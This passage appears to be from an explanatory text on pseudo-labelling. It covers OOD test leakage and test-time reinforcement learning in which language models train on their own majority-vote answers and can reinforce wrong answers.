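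*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows how much a leak can distort an OOD test. In a test on documents, a class that the benchmark labelled OOD had been used to train the model and fit the detector. The detector's AUROC on that class was 0.326, worse than chance. When the researchers left the class out, the AUROC was 0.911. The leak was in the later training data, not the pretraining data, so the effect may differ in size for CLIP.

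### Language models that learn from their own majority answers

Language models can also train on pseudo-labels. The model answers a maths question many times, its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match. Suppose it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right one with 0.3 and another wrong one with 0.2. One gradient step on the logits to raise the expected reward, with a step size of 0.5, changes these probabilities to 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The most common wrong answer becomes more likely, which is confirmation bias again. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

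*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME25 competition problems. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of its answers that agreed with the majority rose to nearly 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a maths-trained model of the same size learned more steadily when it gave more answers per question. More answers make the vote a more reliable estimate of the model's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is correct.

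*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that majority votes can replace true answers in training when the model's mistakes are few and differ from question to question, because the mistakes then tend to cancel out across a batch. Training on the votes mainly improved the accuracy of single answers, and training on true answers still gave better majority accuracy in the end. According to the paper, the method should fail when many questions share the same error.

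Fixing the pseudo-labels in advance can prevent the feedback. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained on stored majority answers from the original model. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels, and performance was comparable. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) instead added true labels, with a selection method that favoured questions whose majority answers were wrong. This substantially reduced the collapse.

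A wrong majority answer to a valid question is a label error rather than OOD contamination. It is like giving a dog the pseudo-label "cat" when the correct label was available. A ship in the animal pool has no correct label among the three classes, so a closer parallel to it would be a question with no valid answer. These experiments didn't test how such questions affect training.
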